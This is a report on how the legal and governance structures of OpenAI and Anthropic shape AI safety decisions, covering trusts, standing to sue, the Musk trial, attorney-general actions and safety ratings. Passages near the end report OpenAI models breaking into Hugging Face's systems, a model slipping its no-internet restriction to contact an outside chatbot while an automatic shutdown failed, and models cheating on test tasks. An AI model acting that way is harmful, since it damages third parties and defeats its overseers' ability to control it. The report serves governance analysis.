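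The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to find directors willing to do so. Stockholders of an ordinary Delaware company cannot dismiss a chief executive directly either, but a majority stockholder could replace the whole board to bring about the dismissal, while the trust can replace only three directors on its own.

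Others doubt that the trustees would want a confrontation over safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The present trustees have had impressive careers in global health, economics, national security and physics, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety, unlike Christiano, a former trustee. They can seek advice from specialists, but it is harder for them to know which warnings to take seriously when Anthropic's managers, who are experts, say a model is safe.

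Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, shows how a company's owner can override the people who guard its mission. Unilever, the owner, had left it an independent board to look after its social mission, and that board tried to stop sales in Israeli-controlled territories. According to Fortune (2026), which summarises an argument by Fried and Reiter, Unilever overrode the board in 2022 by giving its Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell there. It later spun off its ice cream business. Unilever's market value had fallen by at least $20 billion in the months after the boycotts of July 2021, so it had a strong reason to stop the board from costing it that much again.

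Anthropic's trust is in a stronger position than the Ben & Jerry's board because it elects directors of the company that owns the business, so stockholders cannot bypass it simply by going to a parent company. But the Ben & Jerry's example suggests that a failsafe matters most after the guardians have done something expensive, which is also when the public may need those guardians most.

The designers mainly reply that nobody had tried this before. They describe the trust as a "modest experiment", and Anthropic said in 2023 that it was not ready to recommend the design to others. A trust that nobody could change might leave a badly chosen group of trustees in charge for good, since they pick their own successors. That risk is a good reason to have some kind of failsafe, but a weaker reason to let the founders take part in it, because they run the company that the trust is supposed to oversee.

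Anthropic also expected the trustees to concentrate on long-range issues and extreme events, not to supervise ordinary business. They might, for example, ensure that its leaders had incentives to test future models for catastrophic risks and not only to be first to market. On this view, the trustees' lack of direct power over the chief executive or a product is deliberate. Zach Robinson, one of the first trustees, said on leaving the trust that he was impressed by how well Anthropic's commitment to safety had lasted as the company grew. Praise from a departing trustee is weak evidence, but he had seen more of the company from the inside than its critics had.

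Anthropic argues that its seven founders should have extra votes because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Class F share protects the mission against a hostile buyer or impatient investors, and the trust adds a second barrier. Neither does much to protect it against poor judgment by the founders themselves.

### If Anthropic's safety staff want six months

Suppose the model in the test case belongs to Anthropic. The company had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a $3 billion loss would equal about 16 days of revenue. Its managers would probably worry more about losing the company's lead over a competitor.

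Dario Amodei can order the delay, and outside investors can do little about it except sell. They cannot vote him or his sister off the board against the wishes of Founder LLC. The chief executive of an ordinary listed company would have to worry about the next annual meeting, but at Anthropic four founders decide the outcome. If the founders want to be cautious, this structure makes it unusually easy for them.

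If management wants to release the model on schedule, the staff's best hope is the board. In October 2026, its safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust. They could take the warning to the other directors. Any four of the seven directors could order the delay on the ground that it protects the public, so the four in the trust's seats could do so without the other three.

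If those directors disagreed with the staff, the trust could not stop the release itself, unlike the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which has that power at OpenAI. The company may not have to notify the trust of a planned release, so the trustees might have to learn of the dispute from somebody inside the company. They could then replace three directors with people who took the warning more seriously. But if the seventh director sided with management, the nominating committee could keep that director in place, and the new directors would be one vote short of a majority.

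## Who can go to court

A court acts against a company only when somebody brings a case, and that person needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. Usually, only the people to whom directors owe a duty can sue over it, so anyone else needs a different claim. An outsider with proof that OpenAI's directors had ignored its mission could still lose at the first hearing for lack of standing.

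| Plaintiff | Typical claim | What the plaintiff needs | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | A charity's directors misused its assets or ignored its purpose | Authority over the charity | Stop a deal, recover assets, remove directors |
| Donor | The charity broke the conditions of a gift | A gift on specific terms | Make the charity keep to the terms, return assets to charitable use |
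| Stockholder of a Delaware PBC | The directors failed to balance | 2% of the shares, or often $2 million of shares if the company is listed | Make the board reconsider or, less often, pay damages |
| Partner or LLC member | The manager broke the agreement | A stake in the business | Enforce the agreement, award damages |
| Enforcer of a purpose trust | The trustees ignored the trust's purpose | A right to enforce the trust | Make the trustees act, or replace them |
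| User or other injured person | The product caused harm | An injury of his or her own | Award damages, sometimes order changes to the product |

### The attorney general's claim

State attorneys general can sue on the public's behalf over the decisions of OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, because no court would let all of humanity sue. They do not need to own stock, have donated or have been injured. Delaware's attorney general has authority over the Foundation because it is a Delaware corporation, and California's does because the Foundation operates and holds charitable assets there.

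Disputes with an attorney general often end in a settlement, as the one over OpenAI's restructuring did in October 2025. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed the resulting memorandum and can go to court if OpenAI breaks it. Members of the public almost certainly cannot sue to enforce it, because they did not sign it.

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, and without a charity, no attorney general can sue its directors on humanity's behalf for neglecting its mission. An attorney general can only enforce the laws that apply to any business.

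### Donors and *Musk v. OpenAI*

Donors normally have no special right to sue a charity over how it spends their money. But a gift for a specific purpose can create a charitable trust. The charity must then use the gift for that purpose, and the donor may be able to enforce that requirement in court.

Elon Musk relied on this exception in his case against OpenAI. He gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years on the condition, he claimed, that it remain a nonprofit and be open source. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and later accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted more than $130 billion paid back to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the restructuring undone (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

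Musk had standing to challenge OpenAI's restructuring only if his donations had created a trust (Fortune, 2025), and the parties disputed whether they had. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that in March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the plans before a trial because the existence of a trust "remains a toss-up". She found some early emails highly suggestive, but she also saw evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

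OpenAI (2025) then asked her to decide without a trial that there was no trust and that Musk lacked standing. One of its arguments was that he had donated through an intermediary. She rejected this on 15 January 2026 and sent the case to trial. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), she thought that accepting it would greatly reduce the enforcement of charitable trusts. She also cited a private note that Brockman wrote in 2017, while OpenAI was assuring Musk that it wanted to stay a nonprofit. He wrote that if OpenAI became a "b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie".

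Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself, because Musk had no relationship with Microsoft resembling a contract. But she let a jury consider whether Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI break its promises.

The trial began in late April and lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Molo pressed Brockman about a journal entry saying it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out.

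OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations came with no promise that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control, stopped funding OpenAI when they refused, and tried to merge it into Tesla. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors, Daniel Hemel of New York University and John Coates of Harvard, saw no problem with the for-profit business. They pointed to the value it had created for the nonprofit. David Schizer, testifying for Musk, thought that value should have been higher.

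The jury never had to choose between these accounts. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, and he sued in federal court in August 2024, so he could not rely on harm from before August 2021. For the other two claims, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives cut-off dates of August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. Musk's side argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI answered that Musk had stopped donating directly in 2017 and it had set up the for-profit in 2019.

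On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, and Gonzalez Rogers adopted it two days later. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, explains that under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found the claims late. The court therefore did not decide whether a charitable trust existed or whether OpenAI had broken one. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors also did not consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business.

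The jurors answered only questions about timing, so OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, went too far when he told reporters that they had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts".

Musk promised to appeal. Normally he would have to wait until the whole case ended, and his claims that OpenAI and Microsoft unlawfully restricted competition were still undecided. He asked the judge for a separate final judgment that he could appeal at once. By mid-October 2026 she had not granted one and he had filed no notice of appeal. She had also appointed R. David Proctor, a federal judge from Alabama, to mediate. (Musk's company xAI has appealed against OpenAI in a different case, over trade secrets.)

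Higher courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers thought this might make an appeal difficult, the German broadcaster DW reported. The jury's unanimity may not help OpenAI much, however, because an appeals court would review the judge's own findings. Advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026).

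The January ruling is mildly encouraging for donors to other AI nonprofits, though it is only one trial judge's view. The verdict suggests that donors may struggle to know when to sue if a nonprofit changes gradually. OpenAI created its for-profit in 2019, took Microsoft's largest investment in 2023 and restructured in 2025. A court may find a donor's suit premature after the first step and too late after the last. Attorneys general have more time; California's generally has ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets.

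### Stockholders and the 2% rule

A stockholder who believes that directors have harmed an ordinary corporation can bring a derivative suit on the corporation's behalf, and any damages go to the corporation. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, notes that Delaware sets no minimum stake. But the stockholder must have owned stock when the directors made the disputed decision, and usually has to show that the board cannot judge the claim fairly.

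Founders who try to increase their control after their company has listed risk being sued. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) describes suits in Delaware's Court of Chancery challenging such attempts at Meta and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Anthropic's founders arranged their control before the listing and told buyers about it, so a similar suit against them would be much harder to win.

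Stockholders must meet an extra requirement to enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing duty. Under the Delaware Code, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. The $2 million threshold is lower for any company worth more than $100 million.

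An earlier version, the Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019), mentioned only derivative suits. The current version covers every type of action, so stockholders cannot avoid the threshold by suing in their own names.

Anthropic's listing greatly changed this threshold. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026. The shares closed at about $97 on their first day of trading in November.

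- Before the listing: 2% × $965 billion = $19.3 billion
- After the listing: $2 million ÷ $97 ≈ 20,600 shares

The value of the shares that plaintiffs must own is almost 10,000 times smaller than it was in May. Before the listing, only holders as large as Amazon and Google could have sued alone. Now 20 employees with 1,031 shares each could sue together. If Anthropic's board refused the six-month delay, the company's safety staff could therefore sue, provided they owned shares and not just options. They would be suing their own employer, though, and would still have to overcome the directors' safe harbour.

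An advocacy group could also buy Anthropic stock now in case it wants to sue over a later decision. The shares must be worth at least $2 million when it files, so it should buy more than that. An accident that gave the group its strongest reason to sue could also lower the share price. If the price halved, the group would need about 41,200 shares.

The plaintiffs would have little financial reason to sue. Anthropic has at least 10.4 billion shares, so if a suit won the company $100 million, the plaintiffs' 20,600 shares would gain about $200 in value. The certificate can also shield directors from damages, so a plaintiff who cares about the mission would more likely ask the court to make the board reconsider.

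OpenAI Group has not listed, so its stockholders still need the full 2% to sue. At the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking in November, that stake would be worth $25 billion. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft both own far more than 2%. But most of the Foundation's directors would have to approve a suit against a board on which they also sit, and Microsoft has little reason to sue for more caution. If OpenAI lists in 2027, the threshold will fall to $2 million for its stockholders too.

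The 2% rule applies only to the balancing duty. A stockholder can sue over a director's self-dealing without meeting it. If a company's prospectus gave a false account of its safety testing, people who bought shares in the listing could sue under federal securities law, however few they bought. A company can limit some suits in its own documents, for example by requiring stockholders to bring claims about its internal affairs in Delaware.

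Stockholders can also ask to inspect certain company records, such as board minutes, if they have a proper purpose. This is probably the best first step for a small stockholder, and the plaintiffs in the MPower case skipped it.

### Partners and LLC members

A limited partner or LLC member can sue the general partner or manager for breaking the agreement, and can usually also sue on the business's behalf. Delaware sets no minimum stake for either type of suit. The main difficulty is that the agreement may have removed the duty the plaintiff wants to enforce. The agreement can also send disputes to private arbitration, where the public may never hear of them.

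The usual remedy for breach of an agreement is damages, which depend on what the agreement promised. Under OpenAI's capped-profit structure, an investor who was owed a payout could have sued for it. An investor who thought OpenAI was neglecting its mission could have cited the operating agreement, but would have struggled to show a financial loss, since the agreement put the mission ahead of profit. The nonprofit had a much stronger interest in enforcing that term, but it controlled the company's manager, so it could have instructed the company instead of suing it.

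### Enforcing Anthropic's trust

Morley and colleagues explain that only Anthropic and groups of long-standing stockholders can enforce the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has not said how much stock those groups need or how long they must have held it.

While the trustees left one of their seats on Anthropic's board empty in 2026, anyone with the right to enforce the trust could have asked a court to make them fill it, arguing that they were neglecting the trust's purpose. But the company's managers benefited from the vacancy, and its investors had no obvious reason to want a more cautious board. Both groups are more likely to sue trustees for being too cautious than for being too passive.

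Attorneys general can enforce charitable trusts, but they might not be able to enforce Anthropic's. Its trustees must give some weight to stockholders' profits, so a court might well decide that the trust is not charitable.

The trust can also sue. Like any Delaware stockholder, it can ask the Court of Chancery to decide who validly holds a board seat, which protects it if Anthropic refuses to recognise a director the trust has elected. But it probably cannot enforce the balancing duty alone. Its single Class T share is far less than 2% of the company and, because it carries no right to any money, is very unlikely to be worth $2 million. Unless the trust owns other stock, it would need to find a stockholder willing to sue alongside it, and replacing directors would usually be quicker.

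### Users and other injured people

The balancing duty gives outsiders no right to sue, so people harmed by a product have to sue under the same law that applies to any manufacturer or service provider. Fortune reports, for example, that OpenAI faces several wrongful death suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence. The plaintiffs have to prove that the product caused the harm, but they don't have to show that OpenAI's directors breached the balancing duty. Users also have ordinary consumer rights.

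The corporate form still affects whom plaintiffs should sue, because each entity in a group has its own assets. Plaintiffs often name every entity. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI in June, named the Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC, three LLCs and Altman personally as defendants.

In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian news report. Google and SpaceX are not public benefit corporations, so the case against them cannot rest on a balancing duty. Groups that sue over a danger to everyone often struggle to establish standing, because federal courts require an injury that affects the plaintiff in particular.

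### Are attorneys general the only real enforcers?

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have achieved more than anyone else in disputes over OpenAI's structure. They won conditions from OpenAI without a trial, while Musk spent more than two years in court without getting a ruling on the mission. They can also issue subpoenas, have more time to act and don't need to hold a minimum stake. The usual doubts are that their offices are small compared with the companies they oversee, and that elected politicians may prefer popular cases to important ones.

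State attorneys general were still scrutinizing OpenAI in 2026, despite the fear that they would lose interest. Florida sued the company, accusing it of aggressively marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). Less than two weeks later, 42 state attorneys general were investigating its record on user safety, data and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

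California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September into the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's experimental models, and served a subpoena later that month. On 16 November he sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he alleges that the attack was one of at least 80 cyber incidents in which OpenAI failed to control its agents. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly, had published both a technical report and an independent report, and was being singled out for a problem that every major lab has identified.

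Bonta's experience with the subpoena supports the concern about resources. He complained that OpenAI sent only "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. The 2025 memorandum already entitled California to regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, but Bonta still felt he had to sue. An attorney general can hire outside experts for one large deal, as Delaware's did in 2025, but checking every model release would take far more resources.

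The choice of cases gives some support to the concern about politics. Child safety, hidden dangers and a cyberattack are serious subjects, but they are also easier to explain to voters than a neglected duty inside a nonprofit. In May, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organisations, asked Bonta to revisit the 2025 deal because of evidence from the Musk trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Bonta's November suit relies instead on public nuisance and unfair competition, claims he could bring against a company of any form. He may simply have thought these claims would be easier to prove.

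Attorneys general are almost the only ones who can enforce OpenAI's nonprofit mission, and they have not yet asked a court to do so. Injured users can also go to court over the safety of OpenAI's products, as can stockholders after a stock listing. Bonta's suit could change how OpenAI tests models more directly than a case about the mission would, because he is seeking an order against the practices he considers unlawful as well as money. An order would also avoid using charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect, which is where any payment by the Foundation would come from.

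The 2025 conditions also depend on who is attorney general of California. A future attorney general could agree to end the memorandum, and a member of the public who objected would probably have no standing to sue.

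## Whether the legal form changes conduct

Courts have not yet ruled on whether OpenAI or Anthropic follows its mission, so the best evidence about the effect of legal form is how companies behave. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers with the most unusual structures, also get the best ratings for safety practice. But founders who worry about safety are more likely to choose such a structure and more likely to spend money on safety anyway. With so few companies to compare, the effect of the structure is very hard to separate from that of the people who chose it.

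### Safety ratings

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and "risk governance", meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

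The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what AI companies do as well as their written policies. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

Both ratings include governance, so a company could score well partly because the raters reward its structure. The table shows scores with and without the governance area for the five companies that appear in both ratings. The last column is an estimate, because the institute publishes its governance grades only as letters.

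| Company | Form | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Without governance | Score in the Index | Without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 34% | 29% | 2.66 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit parent, over a PBC since October 2025 | 33% | 33% | 2.28 | 2.3 |
| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary of Alphabet | 20% | 23% | 2.01 | 2.0 |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation, founder control | 21% | 23% | 1.32 | 1.3 |
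| xAI | Ordinary corporation, then a SpaceX subsidiary | 16% | 16% | 0.65 | 0.7 |

The circularity is fairly minor. Without the governance scores, OpenAI overtakes Anthropic in the first rating, but both stay well ahead of the other three. The order of all nine companies in the Index stays the same. Legal structure is one of the Index's four governance indicators (the others concern whistleblowing), so it would determine about 4% of the overall grade if the reviewers weighted the four equally. This calculation cannot correct for the possibility that reviewers who admire a company's structure are also more generous in other areas.

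The small number of companies is a bigger problem. If the nine places in the Index were random, Anthropic and OpenAI would take the top two only once in 36 times. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation treats the two labs as independent cases. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the labs are closer to one data point than to two.

Companies without a special mandate also differ widely from each other. In the Index, Google DeepMind scored 0.27 points below OpenAI but 1.68 points above Mistral, which came last. Google scored 5.6 out of 10 for the quality of its whistleblowing policies, between Anthropic's 5.7 and OpenAI's 5.4.

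xAI could in principle provide a before-and-after comparison, because it was a benefit corporation from April 2023 to May 2024. But the first edition of the Index came out after it had given up that status. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation in May 2025. If its own lawyers could overlook the change for a year, the status probably had little effect on daily work.

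Ratings based on documents can also miss what a company does. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's policy promised a model card, a document describing tests and risks, but the company released Grok 4 without one. Tests of the models themselves rank the companies less consistently. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, a testing company whose co-founder, Zico Kolter, also chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's best model cheated on 0.8% of tasks designed to tempt it, and two Anthropic models on 4.1%, but Google's Gemini 4 models were the hardest to manipulate with hidden instructions.

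According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if it became too dangerous. Because these companies have very different structures, this is the least encouraging finding for the view that legal form changes conduct. Anthropic once committed to pausing on its own, but its new policy makes even considering a pause depend partly on what competitors do.

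### Who ordered OpenAI's pauses?

OpenAI has nevertheless paused some of its work twice. In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the tighter security brought significant costs and delays. Monitoring alone increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%.

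The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot for help with its task. An automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

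Management probably made this decision, though OpenAI wrote only that "we" had decided to pause, in an explanation quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Under procedures introduced in August, safety, security and research teams must also pause a run themselves if they cannot identify an alert as false within 30 minutes (Fortune, 2026).

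The committee could still have influenced the pause without ordering it, because executives who know that a committee can overrule them may act before it does. This influence is hard to see from outside. Paul Christiano had joined the committee only 11 days before the incident. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But OpenAI had just watched a safeguard fail and would have had to respond in any case, so the timing doesn't show that his arrival led to the pause.

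OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious. California's attorney general opened his investigation of the Hugging Face attack the same month, and another escape would have hurt OpenAI's business. An ordinary corporation's board could have ordered an 11-day pause for those reasons alone. The pause was also much shorter than the six months in the test case, and OpenAI was not withholding a finished product from paying customers.

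Anthropic, the other large PBC, did not follow OpenAI's example in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. The difference may reflect what each company had found in its own models more than how each is organised.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026 Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms and lost the contract. The Pentagon also designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep defence contractors from using its products.

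In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked in October for a rehearing. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

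As a PBC, Anthropic could openly say it was protecting people outside the company. But an ordinary board could probably have refused too, citing the company's reputation or the risk of losing staff. Google did something similar in 2018, when it chose not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of employees protested.

Press reports attributed the refusal to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no vote on contracts and could have influenced him only through the directors it chose. The trust may have mattered more afterwards, by protecting him. It had gained the right to elect a majority of the board that same month, so investors who wanted to settle with the government could not easily install directors who would do so.

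The refusal did not keep Anthropic out of military work. The Future of Life Institute reports that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed their bans on military use. When an interviewer asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike on a school in Iran, he said he did not know how the military had used Claude. He maintained that the use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

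### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

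The researchers dispute this. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave their account in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator that was helping to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The letter says he tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still working them out.
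- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he did so in discussion with board members and senior executives.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove her access, which it failed to do. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

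All three deny leaking information to the press. Outsiders cannot judge the dispute without seeing what OpenAI's investigation found. Both sides could be partly right if the researchers broke rules that nobody had strictly enforced before.

The dismissals expose a weakness in OpenAI's structure whichever account is correct. Managers can normally fire staff without asking the directors or the committee, and OpenAI said these dismissals were about confidentiality. If firing safety researchers counts as a personnel decision, the special rules for safety and security may not apply to it.

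The committee also relies on such people to learn about risks. Korbak and colleagues say the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak, and have asked OpenAI to keep Sam Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to employees'. If staff are afraid to report problems and outside evaluators see less, the committee will have fewer occasions to use its legal powers because it will hear about fewer risks.

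Companies with other legal forms share this weakness. Three months before the dismissals, reviewers for the Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had whistleblowing records that did not match their written policies.

### Companies owned by foundations

Research outside AI has larger samples and covers longer periods. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has spent decades studying Danish companies controlled by foundations, such as Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) compared foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange with other listed companies. The foundation-owned companies did no worse on stock returns, accounting profits or market value.

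*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. Advocates of the form often cite a Danish estimate that these companies are about six times as likely as others to reach the age of 40. Selection probably explains some of that advantage, because founders rarely leave a failing business to a foundation.

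These studies mostly measure financial performance and survival, not whether a foundation makes its company more careful with the public. Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) examined 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*. The companies did better financially when the foundation's board was more distant from the company's managers. OpenAI has very little of this distance, since its nonprofit and company boards share most of their directors. But a distant foundation may simply be treating its company as an investment, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit is supposed to care about the product.

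Novo Nordisk shows that a foundation can win a dispute with its company's board. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the shares but 77% of the votes. In October 2025, after a disagreement over how much of the board to replace, the company's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave. The foundation's chair became the company's chair the next month.

OpenAI's nonprofit lost a comparable fight in November 2023. But the Danish foundation wanted Novo Nordisk to compete harder in the weight-loss drug market, so the company's staff and suppliers had no financial reason to rebel. The foundation's success is weak evidence about what would happen if a foundation told its company to earn less.

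Danish law also helps, because a government agency supervises these foundations and a founder who has given shares to one generally cannot take them back. Unlike OpenAI, the companies they own rarely need new investors. This legal form can help a brewer last for a century, but it may not help an AI lab much with a decision it has to make in a week.

### Does profit wear every structure down?

One argument is that the pursuit of profit will eventually defeat any private structure. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, 2017) describes a mechanism called "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder who plans to abandon a lab's caution offers 5% above the market price for its shares. A stockholder with $10,000 of shares gains $500 by selling. She might gladly give up $500 to keep the lab cautious, but she owns too little to affect the outcome, so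 she sells. If everyone reasons this way, the bidder wins even though most stockholders would have preferred the cautious lab.

Special share classes at OpenAI and Anthropic block this route. But the Harvard Law Review chapter on AI companies also applies the idea of amoral drift to employees and commercial partners, and the share classes do not remove pressure from those groups.

The history of AI companies strongly supports this argument. OpenAI went from a nonprofit to capped profits and then to no caps within ten years. xAI kept its benefit-corporation status for about 13 months. Dammann's 2024 study of listed PBCs offers some evidence against the argument, but it measured how firmly companies had committed themselves rather than how they behaved when the commitment became hard to keep.

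Four companies weakened their promises to pause, which they could do by rewriting their own policies. OpenAI's nonprofit control has lasted longer, though in a weaker form, because ending it would have required the consent of two attorneys general. This suggests that a safeguard lasts longer when changing it requires the consent of someone outside the company.

A legal structure can also be worth having if it only delays the loss of a safeguard. Suppose a lab has a 10% chance each year of losing its main safeguard. The safeguard's chance of surviving ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If a better legal structure halves the annual risk, that chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The safeguard will probably still fail eventually, but it is more likely to be in place when the most dangerous decisions are made if they come within the decade.

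OpenAI is the strongest example of a legal structure keeping an option open. Its founders set it up as a charity in 2015, mainly for other reasons. Nine years later, its charitable status gave the two attorneys general the authority to review the restructuring and obtain conditions. If OpenAI had started as an ordinary corporation, its board and stockholders could have approved the new structure without asking either of them.

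## What users can find out about the company behind a product

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT users outside Europe, an American who opens an account makes a contract with OpenAI OpCo, LLC, "a Delaware company". The terms do not mention the nonprofit that gave the two attorneys general their authority over OpenAI, or the public benefit corporation beneath it. A user who wants to know who controls OpenAI OpCo has to look elsewhere, and some of the relevant documents are private.

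### The company named in the terms

The terms of service are still the best place to start, because they identify the legal entity on the other side of the contract. For five widely used products, the parties are:

| Product | Contract in the US | Contract in the European Economic Area (EEA) | Who controls the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI OpCo, LLC, a Delaware LLC | OpenAI Ireland Ltd, an Irish company | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC |
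| Claude | Anthropic, PBC, a Delaware PBC | Anthropic Ireland, Limited, an Irish company | Founder LLC and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which share power over the board |
| Gemini | Google LLC, a Delaware LLC | Google Ireland Limited, an Irish company | Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have most of the votes |
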